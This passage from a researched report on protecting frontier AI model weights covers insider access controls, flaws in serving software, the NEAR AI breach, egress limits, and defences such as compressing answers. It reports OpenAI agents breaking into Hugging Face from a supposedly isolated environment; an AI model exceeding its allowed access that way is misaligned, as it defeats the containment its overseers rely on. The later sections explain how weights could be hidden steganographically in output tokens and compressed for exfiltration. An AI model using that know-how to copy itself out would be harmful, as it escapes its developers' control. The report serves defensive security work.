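They would be much stricter than RAND about what people do on that network. Machines with direct access to the weights would sit in separate "weight enclaves" and run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. They would ban interactive coding there, even for interpretability. Researchers often write a few lines of code, look at the result and change them, so having to test and sign every version could turn an afternoon's work into days. Researchers could still try ideas quickly on other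 parts of the isolated network, but without direct access to the weights.

### How many people should have access

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code with limited output, 50 use the weights directly in a sealed room, and 20 make copies. Its example of monthly allowances assumes 50 accounts. If all 100 people allowed to run their own code had accounts, the times for 50 accounts in the table above would halve.

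Permission to copy the weights needs the tightest limit, because the other restrictions don't apply to a copy outside the controlled system. RAND wants several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each duplication of a company's full weights, for example to open a new data centre. They would approve a fixed number of copies, all of which must stay in the controlled system.

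A limit of 20 people is tight, because covering four systems around the clock takes 20 to 24 people, not counting researchers. A company would therefore have to build its systems so that the staff who restart servers can't copy the weights on them.

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access even at the companies taking security most seriously, which he considered far too many. But he also accepted that companies "in some sense" need hundreds of people to have access to do their jobs.

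Part of this dispute is about what counts as access. Staff who can only call approved functions pose much less risk than staff who can open the weight files, and RAND argues that safer interfaces greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. There is a strong case for letting very few people copy the weights, because each extra person adds risk and few jobs require that ability. How much research can be done through restricted interfaces is a harder question, and there is little public evidence about it.

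### Approvals, delays, logs and vetting

Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action, which protects against a single dishonest employee or stolen account. RAND requires it for changes to sensitive code. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar rule for access to the weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, explain why they need access and get a second person's permission when they request it.

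The benefit can be large. In the earlier example of 100 people who each have a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised was 9.5%. To find the chance that at least two are, subtract the chance that nobody is and the chance that exactly one is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ = 1 − 0.9048 − 0.0906 = 0.46%

With 1,000 people, the result is still 26%, so a company with a long access list can't rely on this rule alone. The calculation also leaves out cases where an honest colleague approves a believable request without checking it.

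Some systems also let staff skip approval. RAND calls it critical to close such gaps, including emergency commands that force a change through and ways of opening files directly. In 2025, Anthropic listed "reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the remaining work on its security controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a key between people so that no one can use it alone. They also cite NIST's advice to consider rotating approvers, which makes collusion harder.

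Expiring permissions protect against stolen accounts and forgotten access rights. Anthropic's permissions end automatically after a limited time, and RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access. Someone who steals an account with no active permission has to request access and persuade a second person to approve it, or wait until the real user gets permission.

RAND's SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights can take effect. This gives other staff a chance to notice if an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices uses them to propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The wait would also delay urgent repairs to that code, but if a company lets engineers skip it in an emergency, attackers have a reason to fake an emergency.

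Logs help a company discover a theft and identify who did it, if the thief can't erase them. For SL4, RAND wants the logs sent through a one-way link to a separate network, so that nobody on the main network can edit them. It also wants an alert for any communication that doesn't match a short list of well-understood activities. Such alerts are practical for a server that only answers customers, but researchers regularly try new things, so their work would probably set off many false alarms.

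Vetting addresses bribery, coercion and recruitment by a foreign state. RAND's SL3 programme includes background checks for everyone and extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. A US Department of Defense report cited by RAND found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. Better reporting might have stopped some of those thefts, but colleagues apparently saw no warning signs in most of the others.

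For people with direct access, SL4 calls for something like the US military's Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. SL4 also includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, which seem to deter some misconduct, though it is unclear how well they predict it.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, with interviews of the employee and their references at the top two. Only people at the highest level could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states or would need the government's help. Closer monitoring also burdens honest employees, and the NIST guidance warns that using personnel records to look for threats could raise serious privacy concerns.

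### What companies have done, and the cost to research

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had introduced two-person approval, expiring permissions and stricter reviews of code changes. But its security standard at the time didn't cover "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for them.

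Anthropic said that its code reviews had not significantly slowed engineering. It gave no figures, and the statement doesn't cover the time researchers spend asking for access. It kept reviews fast partly by having its own model, Claude, help with routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That is a reasonable way to save time, but it gives an attacker a reason to make a malicious change look routine.

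OpenAI's early measures mostly limited what staff could find out. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had separated teams working on projects such as its o1 model, restricted entry to some rooms with fingerprint scans and isolated part of its infrastructure from outside networks. One employee complained that "you either had everything or nothing", according to Design & Reuse. All-or-nothing access is inconvenient for people who need only one part of a project, and it is also poor security because they get the rest as well.

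In 2025, OpenAI laid off members of the team that protected its weights and other secrets, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The company said it was adapting to a wider range of threats as it grew.

More recent reports suggest that OpenAI has started to devote more resources to internal security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites a source who said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. Five people said that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI answered that the repository doesn't contain the weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. That would stop an ordinary programmer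 from finding the weights in the code, but outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's answer how many people can run their own programs on the systems that hold the weights.

Competition may be one reason for the slow progress. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The five people cited by AsiaOne said some staff who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company invests heavily in security.

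These restrictions would probably affect interpretability research the most. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives users full access to the weights, so it doesn't fit any of the three arrangements as it stands. Nevo reports that experts dispute whether the research needs full access. With limits on output, researchers would have to do nearly all their analysis on the protected server and take out only the conclusions. If one layer produces 8,000 activations per token at 16 bits each, a monthly share of 17 MB would hold that layer's activations for about 1,000 tokens, or a page or two of text.

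Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on weights to interfere less with daily work than strong protection for research ideas, which are much more scattered. A company can restrict access to its weights and still let researchers talk freely about their methods.

The clearest public example of security slowing research comes from OpenAI, though its measures were meant to contain AI models rather than restrict staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company tightened its research environments after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI paused work on its Astra model that didn't meet the new requirements, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. eWeek's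 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also mentions slower training cycles. No AI company seems to have published a similar estimate for stopping staff from copying weights.

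## How internet-connected systems give outsiders a path to the weights

When a company sells access to a model over the internet, anyone with an account can send data to a machine that holds decrypted weights. The answers don't contain the weights, so ordinary use doesn't expose them. But if the software that handles a request has a flaw, an attacker may be able to run their own program on that machine. Outsiders can also get in through employees, whose laptops are online too.

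### From a customer's request to the GPU

Companies arrange their systems differently, but a request typically goes through these stages:

1. Public interface. A web server accepts the customer's encrypted connection, decrypts the request and passes it on.
2. Gateway. A program checks the customer's API key, applies usage limits, filters the content and picks a group of servers.
3. Scheduler. The request waits in a queue until a server has room for it.
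4. Serving software. A program on the GPU server converts the text to tokens, decodes any images or video, and groups the request with others.
5. GPU. The chips run the model and produce the answer one token at a time.
6. Return. The serving software converts the tokens to text, and the answer goes back through the gateway, which may filter it again.

The machines in the first three stages don't hold weights. An attacker who takes over one of them can read customers' requests, send anything to the machines further in, and perhaps find passwords that work elsewhere. The serving software is the first component that loads the weights, so an attacker who exploits a flaw to run code inside it can usually copy them.

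A firewall won't stop an attack hidden in a request, because requests have to reach the serving software for the system to work. The gateway's filters mostly screen for forbidden topics and may well miss a malformed image file designed to exploit a decoder.

Other programs manage the whole cluster by deciding which machines run which software. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, names Slurm and Kubernetes as common choices. Customers' requests don't normally pass through these programs, but anyone who controls them can start a program on a GPU server.

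### From an employee's laptop to the cluster

An attacker who takes over an employee's laptop can log in to the cluster with that employee's permissions. An attacker can also go through the company's code, which is slower. Employees send changes to a code repository, an automated system builds the new version, and cluster tools install it on the servers. If a malicious change gets through review, it will run on the servers that hold the weights without the attacker logging in to them. Reviewers have a lot to check, since a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

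Employees also download outside software and models. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. Affected versions could run code hidden in a downloaded model's files as soon as the server started, before any customer sent a request. A researcher comparing an open model with the company's own could have brought that code inside through what looked, in the firewall's records, like a routine download.

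The developers only partly fixed this flaw in version 0.14.0. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* reports that version 0.14.1 still overrode a user's instruction not to trust downloaded code when it loaded Kimi K2.5 or one other model.

### Why serving needs the internet and training doesn't

A customer's request has to reach a machine that holds the weights, and the answer has to come back within seconds. A company therefore can't serve the public from a network with no outside connection, though it can choose how much software the request passes through.

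A training run doesn't have to respond to anyone outside the company, so the company can collect the training data beforehand, check it and carry it in on disks. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 TB, which would fit on a few hard drives. The finished weights have to leave the training system only when the company wants to use them elsewhere.

Guo and Tomlinson point out that training often draws on live data from external sources. Reinforcement learning may also need websites and tools for the model to practise on. A company can copy or simulate many of these inside an isolated network, though this costs money and loses some realism. Most other reasons for keeping training machines online are about convenience, such as installing new software packages quickly or working from home.

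### Flaws that researchers and attackers have found

Most public reports of these flaws concern widely available software and come from security companies, which have a reason to stress how serious the flaws are because they sell protection against them. In most cases, though, the software's developers confirmed the problem by releasing a fix.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. A malicious container could use the flaw to escape this separation and take full control of the host machine. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments and said an attacker could steal other customers' models on the same hardware, according to The Hacker News (2025).

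Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three flaws in Triton, Nvidia's program for serving many kinds of models, and lists model theft among the risks. An outsider without an account could combine the flaws to take over the server. Nvidia fixed more than a dozen Triton flaws at the same time, according to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models*.

Developers spread one security flaw by copying each other's code. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces it through Meta's Llama Stack, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Each program accepted messages on an unprotected internal connection and handled them in a way that could run an attacker's code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note saying it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo found thousands of connections using the same messaging system open to the internet, some clearly on servers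 in commercial use. That system has many other uses, so the number of vulnerable AI servers was probably lower.

Customers could reach two other vLLM flaws with ordinary requests. The first was in a feature that accepts embeddings in place of text. Underhill (2025) reports in *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* that anyone with API access could potentially exploit the flaw to run code in the serving program. RAND's method for letting staff fine-tune a model without seeing its weights also has them send embeddings, so a company using it would need software that handles malformed embeddings safely.

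The second flaw involved images and video, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* measures vLLM's reach by its 3 million monthly downloads. That figure includes repeated automatic installations, so it is a poor guide to how many servers were vulnerable.

Supporting software has also had security flaws. LMCache saves intermediate results so that serving software doesn't have to recompute them. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers without an account could run code on an LMCache server if the operator had made it reachable from the network.

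The table shows when fixes became available and how close to the weights an attacker's code would have been.

| Software | Fix | Next to the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Container Toolkit | By July 2025 | Yes, for every customer on the machine |
| Triton | August 2025 | Yes |
| Llama Stack (copied flaw) | October 2024 | Yes |
| vLLM and TensorRT-LLM (copied flaw) | May 2025 | Yes |
| Max Server (copied flaw) | June 2025 | Yes |
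| SGLang (copied flaw) | Incomplete when Oligo published | Yes |
| vLLM (embeddings) | November 2025 | Yes |
| vLLM (images and video) | January 2026 | Yes |
| LMCache | None when reported in October 2026 | Probably |

Wiz told Nvidia about the Triton flaws in May 2025, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*. Anyone else who knew of the flaws had up to three months to exploit them before a fix existed, and operators then had to install it.

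Attackers also target the software that organises work on clusters. Oligo mentions ShadowRay, a campaign that exploited Ray to put cryptocurrency miners on other people's GPUs. Ray divides AI work among many machines, and by default it accepted jobs without a login because its developers meant it for trusted networks. The attackers wanted computing power, but the same access could have let them copy any weights on those machines. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in Kestra, which automates sequences of computing jobs, to its list of flaws under active attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

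The same update included LiteLLM, a gateway that businesses use to connect their applications to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported on two LiteLLM flaws that October. A customer's gateway typically holds API keys, so an intruder there could run up bills or read conversations but would have no more access to the provider's weights than any other customer. A flaw in the provider's own internet-facing servers is more useful to someone trying to steal weights. In November 2026, the developers of NGINX, a widely used web server, fixed a ten-year-old flaw that let outsiders run code on servers, according to The Hacker News' *10-Year-Old NGINX HTTP/2 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code on Servers* (2026).

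None of these reports describes a theft of secret weights. Frontier companies also write much of their own serving software, so a flaw in vLLM doesn't necessarily affect them. But Oligo notes that SGLang's project page lists xAI among its users. Private software isn't automatically safer, because although it is harder for outsiders to study, fewer people are looking for its flaws.

### A breach of a confidential server

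On November 8, 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder then moved into the company's wider infrastructure, downloaded the account details of about 100 users and got into 18 AI agents on an older system. The intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

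Confidential computing did not stop the intruder because the flaw was in software running inside the protected environment. NEAR AI serves open models, so the intruder had no reason to steal weights, but the same access would probably have exposed the weights of a secret model.

NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to SGLang's developers, who apparently hadn't known about it. The company had published the code for its confidential service so that customers and anyone else could check what was running, but that didn't prevent this attack.

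### More sites and more kinds of chips

A popular model runs in many data centres, often on several companies' clouds. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Each type of chip needs its own drivers and low-level code and has different security features. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre where they run.

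Each site that holds the weights adds to the risk of theft, as does each person with access. A single flaw in the software the sites share may expose all of them at once, and the weights then stay exposed until the company has updated every site.

Weights are even harder to protect at customer sites, where the developer doesn't run the building or the network. NVIDIA describes a conflict between AI companies, which protect their models by serving them from the cloud, and businesses that want to process data on machines they control. It proposes using confidential computing so the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights on a customer's premises. But the customer's staff can reach the hardware, so physical attacks such as TEE.fail are a greater danger there.

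### How AI changes the pace

A software flaw is most dangerous between the time an attacker learns of it and the time the last server gets the fix. AI systems that find flaws can help attackers start sooner. Attackers can use them to search for flaws that nobody has reported. They can also have an AI system compare the old and new versions of an open-source program to work out what a fix repaired, then attack servers that don't have the fix yet.

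Defenders can use the same tools on their own code before they release it, and AI can help write the fixes. But Nevo expects attackers to benefit first, because they can try a new tool immediately, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate its use across important systems.

Nevo's argument is convincing for the near term. Even if AI writes a fix in minutes, installing it takes time because the company has to test it, restart GPU servers and reload terabytes of weights. RAND's 24-hour wait for changes to code that handles the weights would give outsiders another day to exploit a known flaw. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that lost computing time makes it harder to decide when to shut down a machine that may be compromised.

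Attackers can use AI this way without a frontier company's permission. On November 4, four days before its breach, NEAR AI published an article explaining why its "uncensored" cybersecurity models were available to every account.

It is less clear whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage in the long term. Defenders have the source code and can choose to write less of it, and once they remove a flaw, nobody can use it again. The NGINX flaw survived for a decade in some of the world's most closely studied software, which suggests that many old flaws remain undiscovered. If AI companies find and fix most of these before attackers find them, their systems could become safer than they were before AI.

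### Reducing what an intruder can reach

The mildest measure is network segmentation, which divides a network into parts and blocks every connection between them that the service doesn't need. The four zones in Guo and Tomlinson's draft, for access, computing, storage and management, are a natural way to divide the network. For instance, the public web server might be allowed to contact the gateway but not the storage that holds the weight files.

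Segmentation would have kept outsiders away from the internal connections that Oligo found and from exposed LMCache servers. It might also have stopped NEAR AI's intruder from getting beyond the first server. It costs little because data centres already have most of the equipment. But it doesn't block malicious requests, so companies also need to monitor the connections they permit. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that ordinary monitoring methods may be infeasible at the data rates of AI systems.

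Dedicated machines give more protection. If a GPU server runs only one company's model, an attacker who escapes from a container finds no other company's data on that server. The company can also move risky work to machines without weights. For example, a separate server could decode customers' images and video and send only the resulting pixels to the GPU server. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the decoder would then control a machine that holds no weights. Dedicated machines cost more because they sit idle when demand is low, and each extra processing step adds delay.

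A company can also cut the serving code down to what one model needs. General-purpose programs such as vLLM support hundreds of models and can download them from public sites. A company that serves only its own model can delete those features, along with their flaws. Nevo wants the US government to develop tools for rewriting software more safely and for formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. A small program is much easier to verify than a large one. But engineers would have to repeat some of this work whenever they added a feature, and the server would still depend on the chip maker's drivers.

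### One-way links and isolated networks

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and highly capable state. Later designs for SL5 are consistent with that judgement, because they remove the internet connection or restrict it so severely that the system can no longer serve the general public in the usual way.

Fixed-function hardware, which does one job and can't run new programs, is the strongest way to guard a connection that has to exist. A data diode, for example, has a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, so data can't travel backwards whatever software an attacker installs. A service that answers questions needs at least one link in each direction, so an attacker could still hide commands in the questions and stolen data in the answers. But the company can check each direction separately, with equipment that an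 intruder on the GPU server can't reprogram.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities built this way, with strictly separated parts, data diodes and formally verified rules for passing data between the parts. It concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. However, they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so the claim that they can be built today still needs a practical test.

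Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, see limited benefit in adding security controls to general-purpose systems. They favour first deciding which losses to prevent, then designing the whole facility to prevent them, with fixed software, no networking and few people on site.

Complete isolation is the strictest measure, and it suits training and research best. Thiergart and colleagues design their SL5 network to resist an operation by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The network has no external connections or public-facing parts. Where an encrypted link joins two sites, the data passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one isn't enough to expose it.

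The enclaves that hold the weights can't connect to one another over a network. Each must fit in a single facility, and any transfer too large for its narrow outgoing link has to travel on encrypted disks. That would make it very hard to train one model across several sites. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a full set of 16-bit weight adjustments takes up 5.6 TB. A courier could easily carry that much but might manage only one trip a day, and training normally combines adjustments at every step. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning could work with daily deliveries, though they call the idea speculative.

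Isolated networks still need data and software from outside, and either could carry an attack. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate area for automatic and human checks, but they admit that reliably detecting malicious content is still an unsolved research problem. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposedly isolated, so companies need to test their isolation instead of assuming it works.

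These designs will take years to build. Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but some of the necessary chips may not be ready by then.

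An AI company could train and use its strongest model on isolated systems and sell only weaker models online. Thiergart and colleagues think this could make commercial sense once AI can do most AI research, because the company would then gain more from using the model for research than from selling access to it. Until then, competition pushes companies to sell their best models, and every copy that serves the public has to run on a machine that strangers can send data to.

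## Limiting how much data can leave

An intruder who reaches a server with a model's weights in memory still has to move a very large file to a machine elsewhere. A company can cap how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, which security engineers call an egress limit, to give someone time to notice and stop the transfer. But the cap must still allow the traffic customers need, which is a lot of text for a popular model.

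### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs is the size of the files, after any compression, divided by the outgoing rate available:

time = compressed size ÷ outgoing rate

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which gives these times:

| Outgoing rate | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
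| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |

If the security team takes an hour to respond to an alarm, the alarm is useless at the highest of these rates and very useful at the lowest. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thief who controls 10,000 servers could take one ten-thousandth of the weights from each and finish before anyone reacts. A theft that takes years, however, may yield a model that nobody wants any more. An egress limit is most useful when it turns a theft that takes minutes into one that takes days.

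### How much the answers could carry

A model picks each token of its answer from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, one token can carry at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

An intruder who controlled every token from a service that produces a trillion tokens a day could send out about 2 TB of data a day. They could extract one terabyte of weights in less than 12 hours, and the number of tokens leaving the service would look normal.

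One customer account is far less useful to a thief. At 100 tokens per second, it could receive about 18 MB a day, so collecting 1 TB would take 153 years. With 10,000 such accounts, it would take less than six days. The roughly 480 billion tokens needed would cost $12 million at an illustrative price of $25 per million, which a government could easily afford.

If the stolen weights went out as gibberish, customers would complain and staff might notice it in the logs. A careful thief would use steganography, which hides data in something that looks ordinary. If the software on the server chooses between "big" and "large" according to the next bit of the weights, an accomplice who receives the answer can read that bit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* cites a method that hides up to 5 bits per word, which makes the hidden data up to roughly a tenth of the size of the text.

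AI companies rarely publish how much text they send. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB, so a limit set at the level of normal traffic would delay a thief by only about a day. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and miscalculates a trillion tokens at 2 bytes each as 500 GB instead of 2 TB. It also assumes that half of OpenRouter's tokens are output, where a commenter on the post thinks 10% is more plausible. Making both changes gives 0.8 TB, close to the original estimate because they nearly cancel out.

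The same commenter suggests that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day and that the weights take up 1 to 10 TB. Both ranges are wide, but they also point to a delay of about a day.

### Compressing stolen weights

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Companies also compress weights for inference, but they need a format that chips can expand quickly every time they use it. A thief can compress the weights more heavily, because they have to be expanded only once and further training can then recover some of the performance lost.

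*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes a method that exploits this difference:

1. Divide each layer's weights into small groups.
2. Find groups that resemble each other, and make a codebook with one typical example of each kind.
3. Replace each group with the number of its closest match in the codebook. If a group has 16 weights and the codebook has 256 entries, this takes 8 bits per group, or half a bit per weight.
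4. Compress the remaining errors the same way, in up to four rounds.
5. After the theft, rebuild approximate weights from the codebook and train the model for a while.

The researchers tried this on two small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba and tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
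|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

In the main result, the 1.15-bit version of the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The paper describes this as 16 times compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair used a billion tokens of training text, about 0.014% of what Alibaba used to train the original. Random weights given the same extra training scored no better than guessing, so nearly all the compressed model's knowledge must have come from the stolen weights.

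The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. At about 3 bits, an existing compression method did just as well without this technique.

The paper also suggests that compression of 100 times or more may be possible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compressed the weights of Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction, and found a very low average squared error, but they didn't test the compressed model. The error also depends on the size of the original weights, which tend to be smaller in bigger models. If the weights were independent numbers following a bell curve, any method that used 0.1 bits per weight would leave an error of at least 87% of their variance. Real weights have some patterns that a compressor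 can exploit, but showing that they have enough would require a compressed model that works.

A company should probably plan for a thief who can compress the weights to well below 4 bits each. How far below is uncertain for a model like Kimi K3, which has 400 times as many parameters as the larger of the two models tested.

### What compression does to the time

The same paper estimates how long it would take to smuggle out a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly the size it assumes for GPT-4, inside answers to fake customers:

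days = (size × compression) ÷ (bits sent per account per day × accounts × hidden share)

At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 3.6 TB. The researchers assume at most 200,000 fake accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and that a tenth of each answer can hide data. Their compression of 32 times would leave half a bit per weight. Putting their upper limits into the formula gives the following times:

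| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The researchers also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so the chance of finishing undetected is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of days the theft takes. With text alone, compression raises that chance from 0.25% to 83%.

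These figures are rough, and the chance of detection is the least reliable. The model keeps it at 0.1% whether the thief uses ten accounts or 200,000, and leaves out the risk that someone notices the computing needed to compress the weights on the server. Half a bit per weight is also slightly below the lowest setting the researchers tried on either Qwen2 model. Even at 0.58 bits, the smaller model lost 8 points, and its uncertainty about the next token in ordinary web text rose 2.7-fold.

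The difference between the rows is more reliable, because images, sound and video are much bigger than text. As an inexpensive precaution, the paper recommends running the software that produces images or speech on separate machines, so that only text has to leave the servers with the language model's weights. If the speech software has valuable weights of its own, those would still need protection.

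The researchers tested three other defences. One was to train the model so that its weights resemble each other less, which makes them harder to compress. This raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10%.

Another was to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. In the attention part of a model, for example, two matrices Q and K matter only through their product QᵀK. The company can pick any invertible matrix O, replace Q with O⁻ᵀQ and K with OK, and get the same product:

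(O⁻ᵀQ)ᵀ(OK) = QᵀO⁻¹OK = QᵀK

But the thief can calculate that product too and use it to put every stolen piece into a standard form. In the researchers' test, one recovered layer needed only tens of training steps to work inside another model. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so this defence might still slow a thief down and force them to use more computing.

The third was a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary fine-tuning, though the researchers didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. The company could use the watermark to identify which data centre to investigate after a theft, but it wouldn't prevent the theft.

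### Sending the same answers in fewer bits

A company can lower its egress limit without turning customers away if it compresses the answers. Ryan Greenblatt proposed this in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The company would split its service between an inner data centre that holds the weights and an outer one that deals with customers. Both would also have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate.

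The weaker model predicts each token of the strong model's answer, and a method called arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for tokens the weaker model rated as more likely. A token with predicted probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits, so a token given a 90% chance takes about 0.15 bits and one given a 0.1% chance takes about 10. The outer data centre makes the same predictions with its own copy of the weaker model and recovers the exact text. Customers' questions don't have to be sent back out, and the strong model's private reasoning can usually stay inside.

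A small experiment for Greenblatt's post compressed text to below 1 bit per token, using small models that always chose the most likely token. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested the idea on real chatbot conversations. A general-purpose model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and small add-ons trained for particular topics reduced it to 9%. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible reduced maths and coding answers to about 3%, but changed the wording.

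Their most extreme method sends yes-or-no replies instead of text. A small model, Anthropic's Haiku, drafts an answer and asks the larger Opus ten questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. Depending on the test, Haiku then corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers it had got wrong and Opus had got right. Much of the improvement came from Haiku rethinking its answer. On one set of algebra problems, it did slightly better answering its own questions than asking Opus. Rinberg says the method is not ready for commercial use.

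| How the company sends answers | Time to steal 1 TB, by Rinberg's estimate |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed text | 1 day |
| Compressed with a general model | 5 days |
| Compressed with topic add-ons | 10 days |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always worked | 250 days |

This design protects the weights by capping how much data can cross the link between the inner and outer data centres. Inspecting the decoded text would not reliably reveal theft, because an intruder in the inner data centre could send encrypted weights over the link, and the outer data centre would decode them into fluent text much like an answer from the weaker model.

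Greenblatt's stronger hope was that a company's best model might send out less data in its whole commercial life than its weights contain, so a thief could never collect a full copy through that link. He imagined GPT-6 writing a short book for every person on Earth. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would total 10 TB, while the weights would take up 100 TB.

Traffic seems to have grown faster than Greenblatt expected, and model weights more slowly. A trillion tokens a day at 1 bit each is 125 GB, enough to carry out 1 TB of weights in eight days. The stronger version of his plan therefore looks unworkable for a popular model, though it might work for one that a company sells to few customers or keeps for its own research. Greenblatt gave the plan about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to use physical methods, and a 60% chance of being a useful extra defence.

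### Re-running answers to find hidden data

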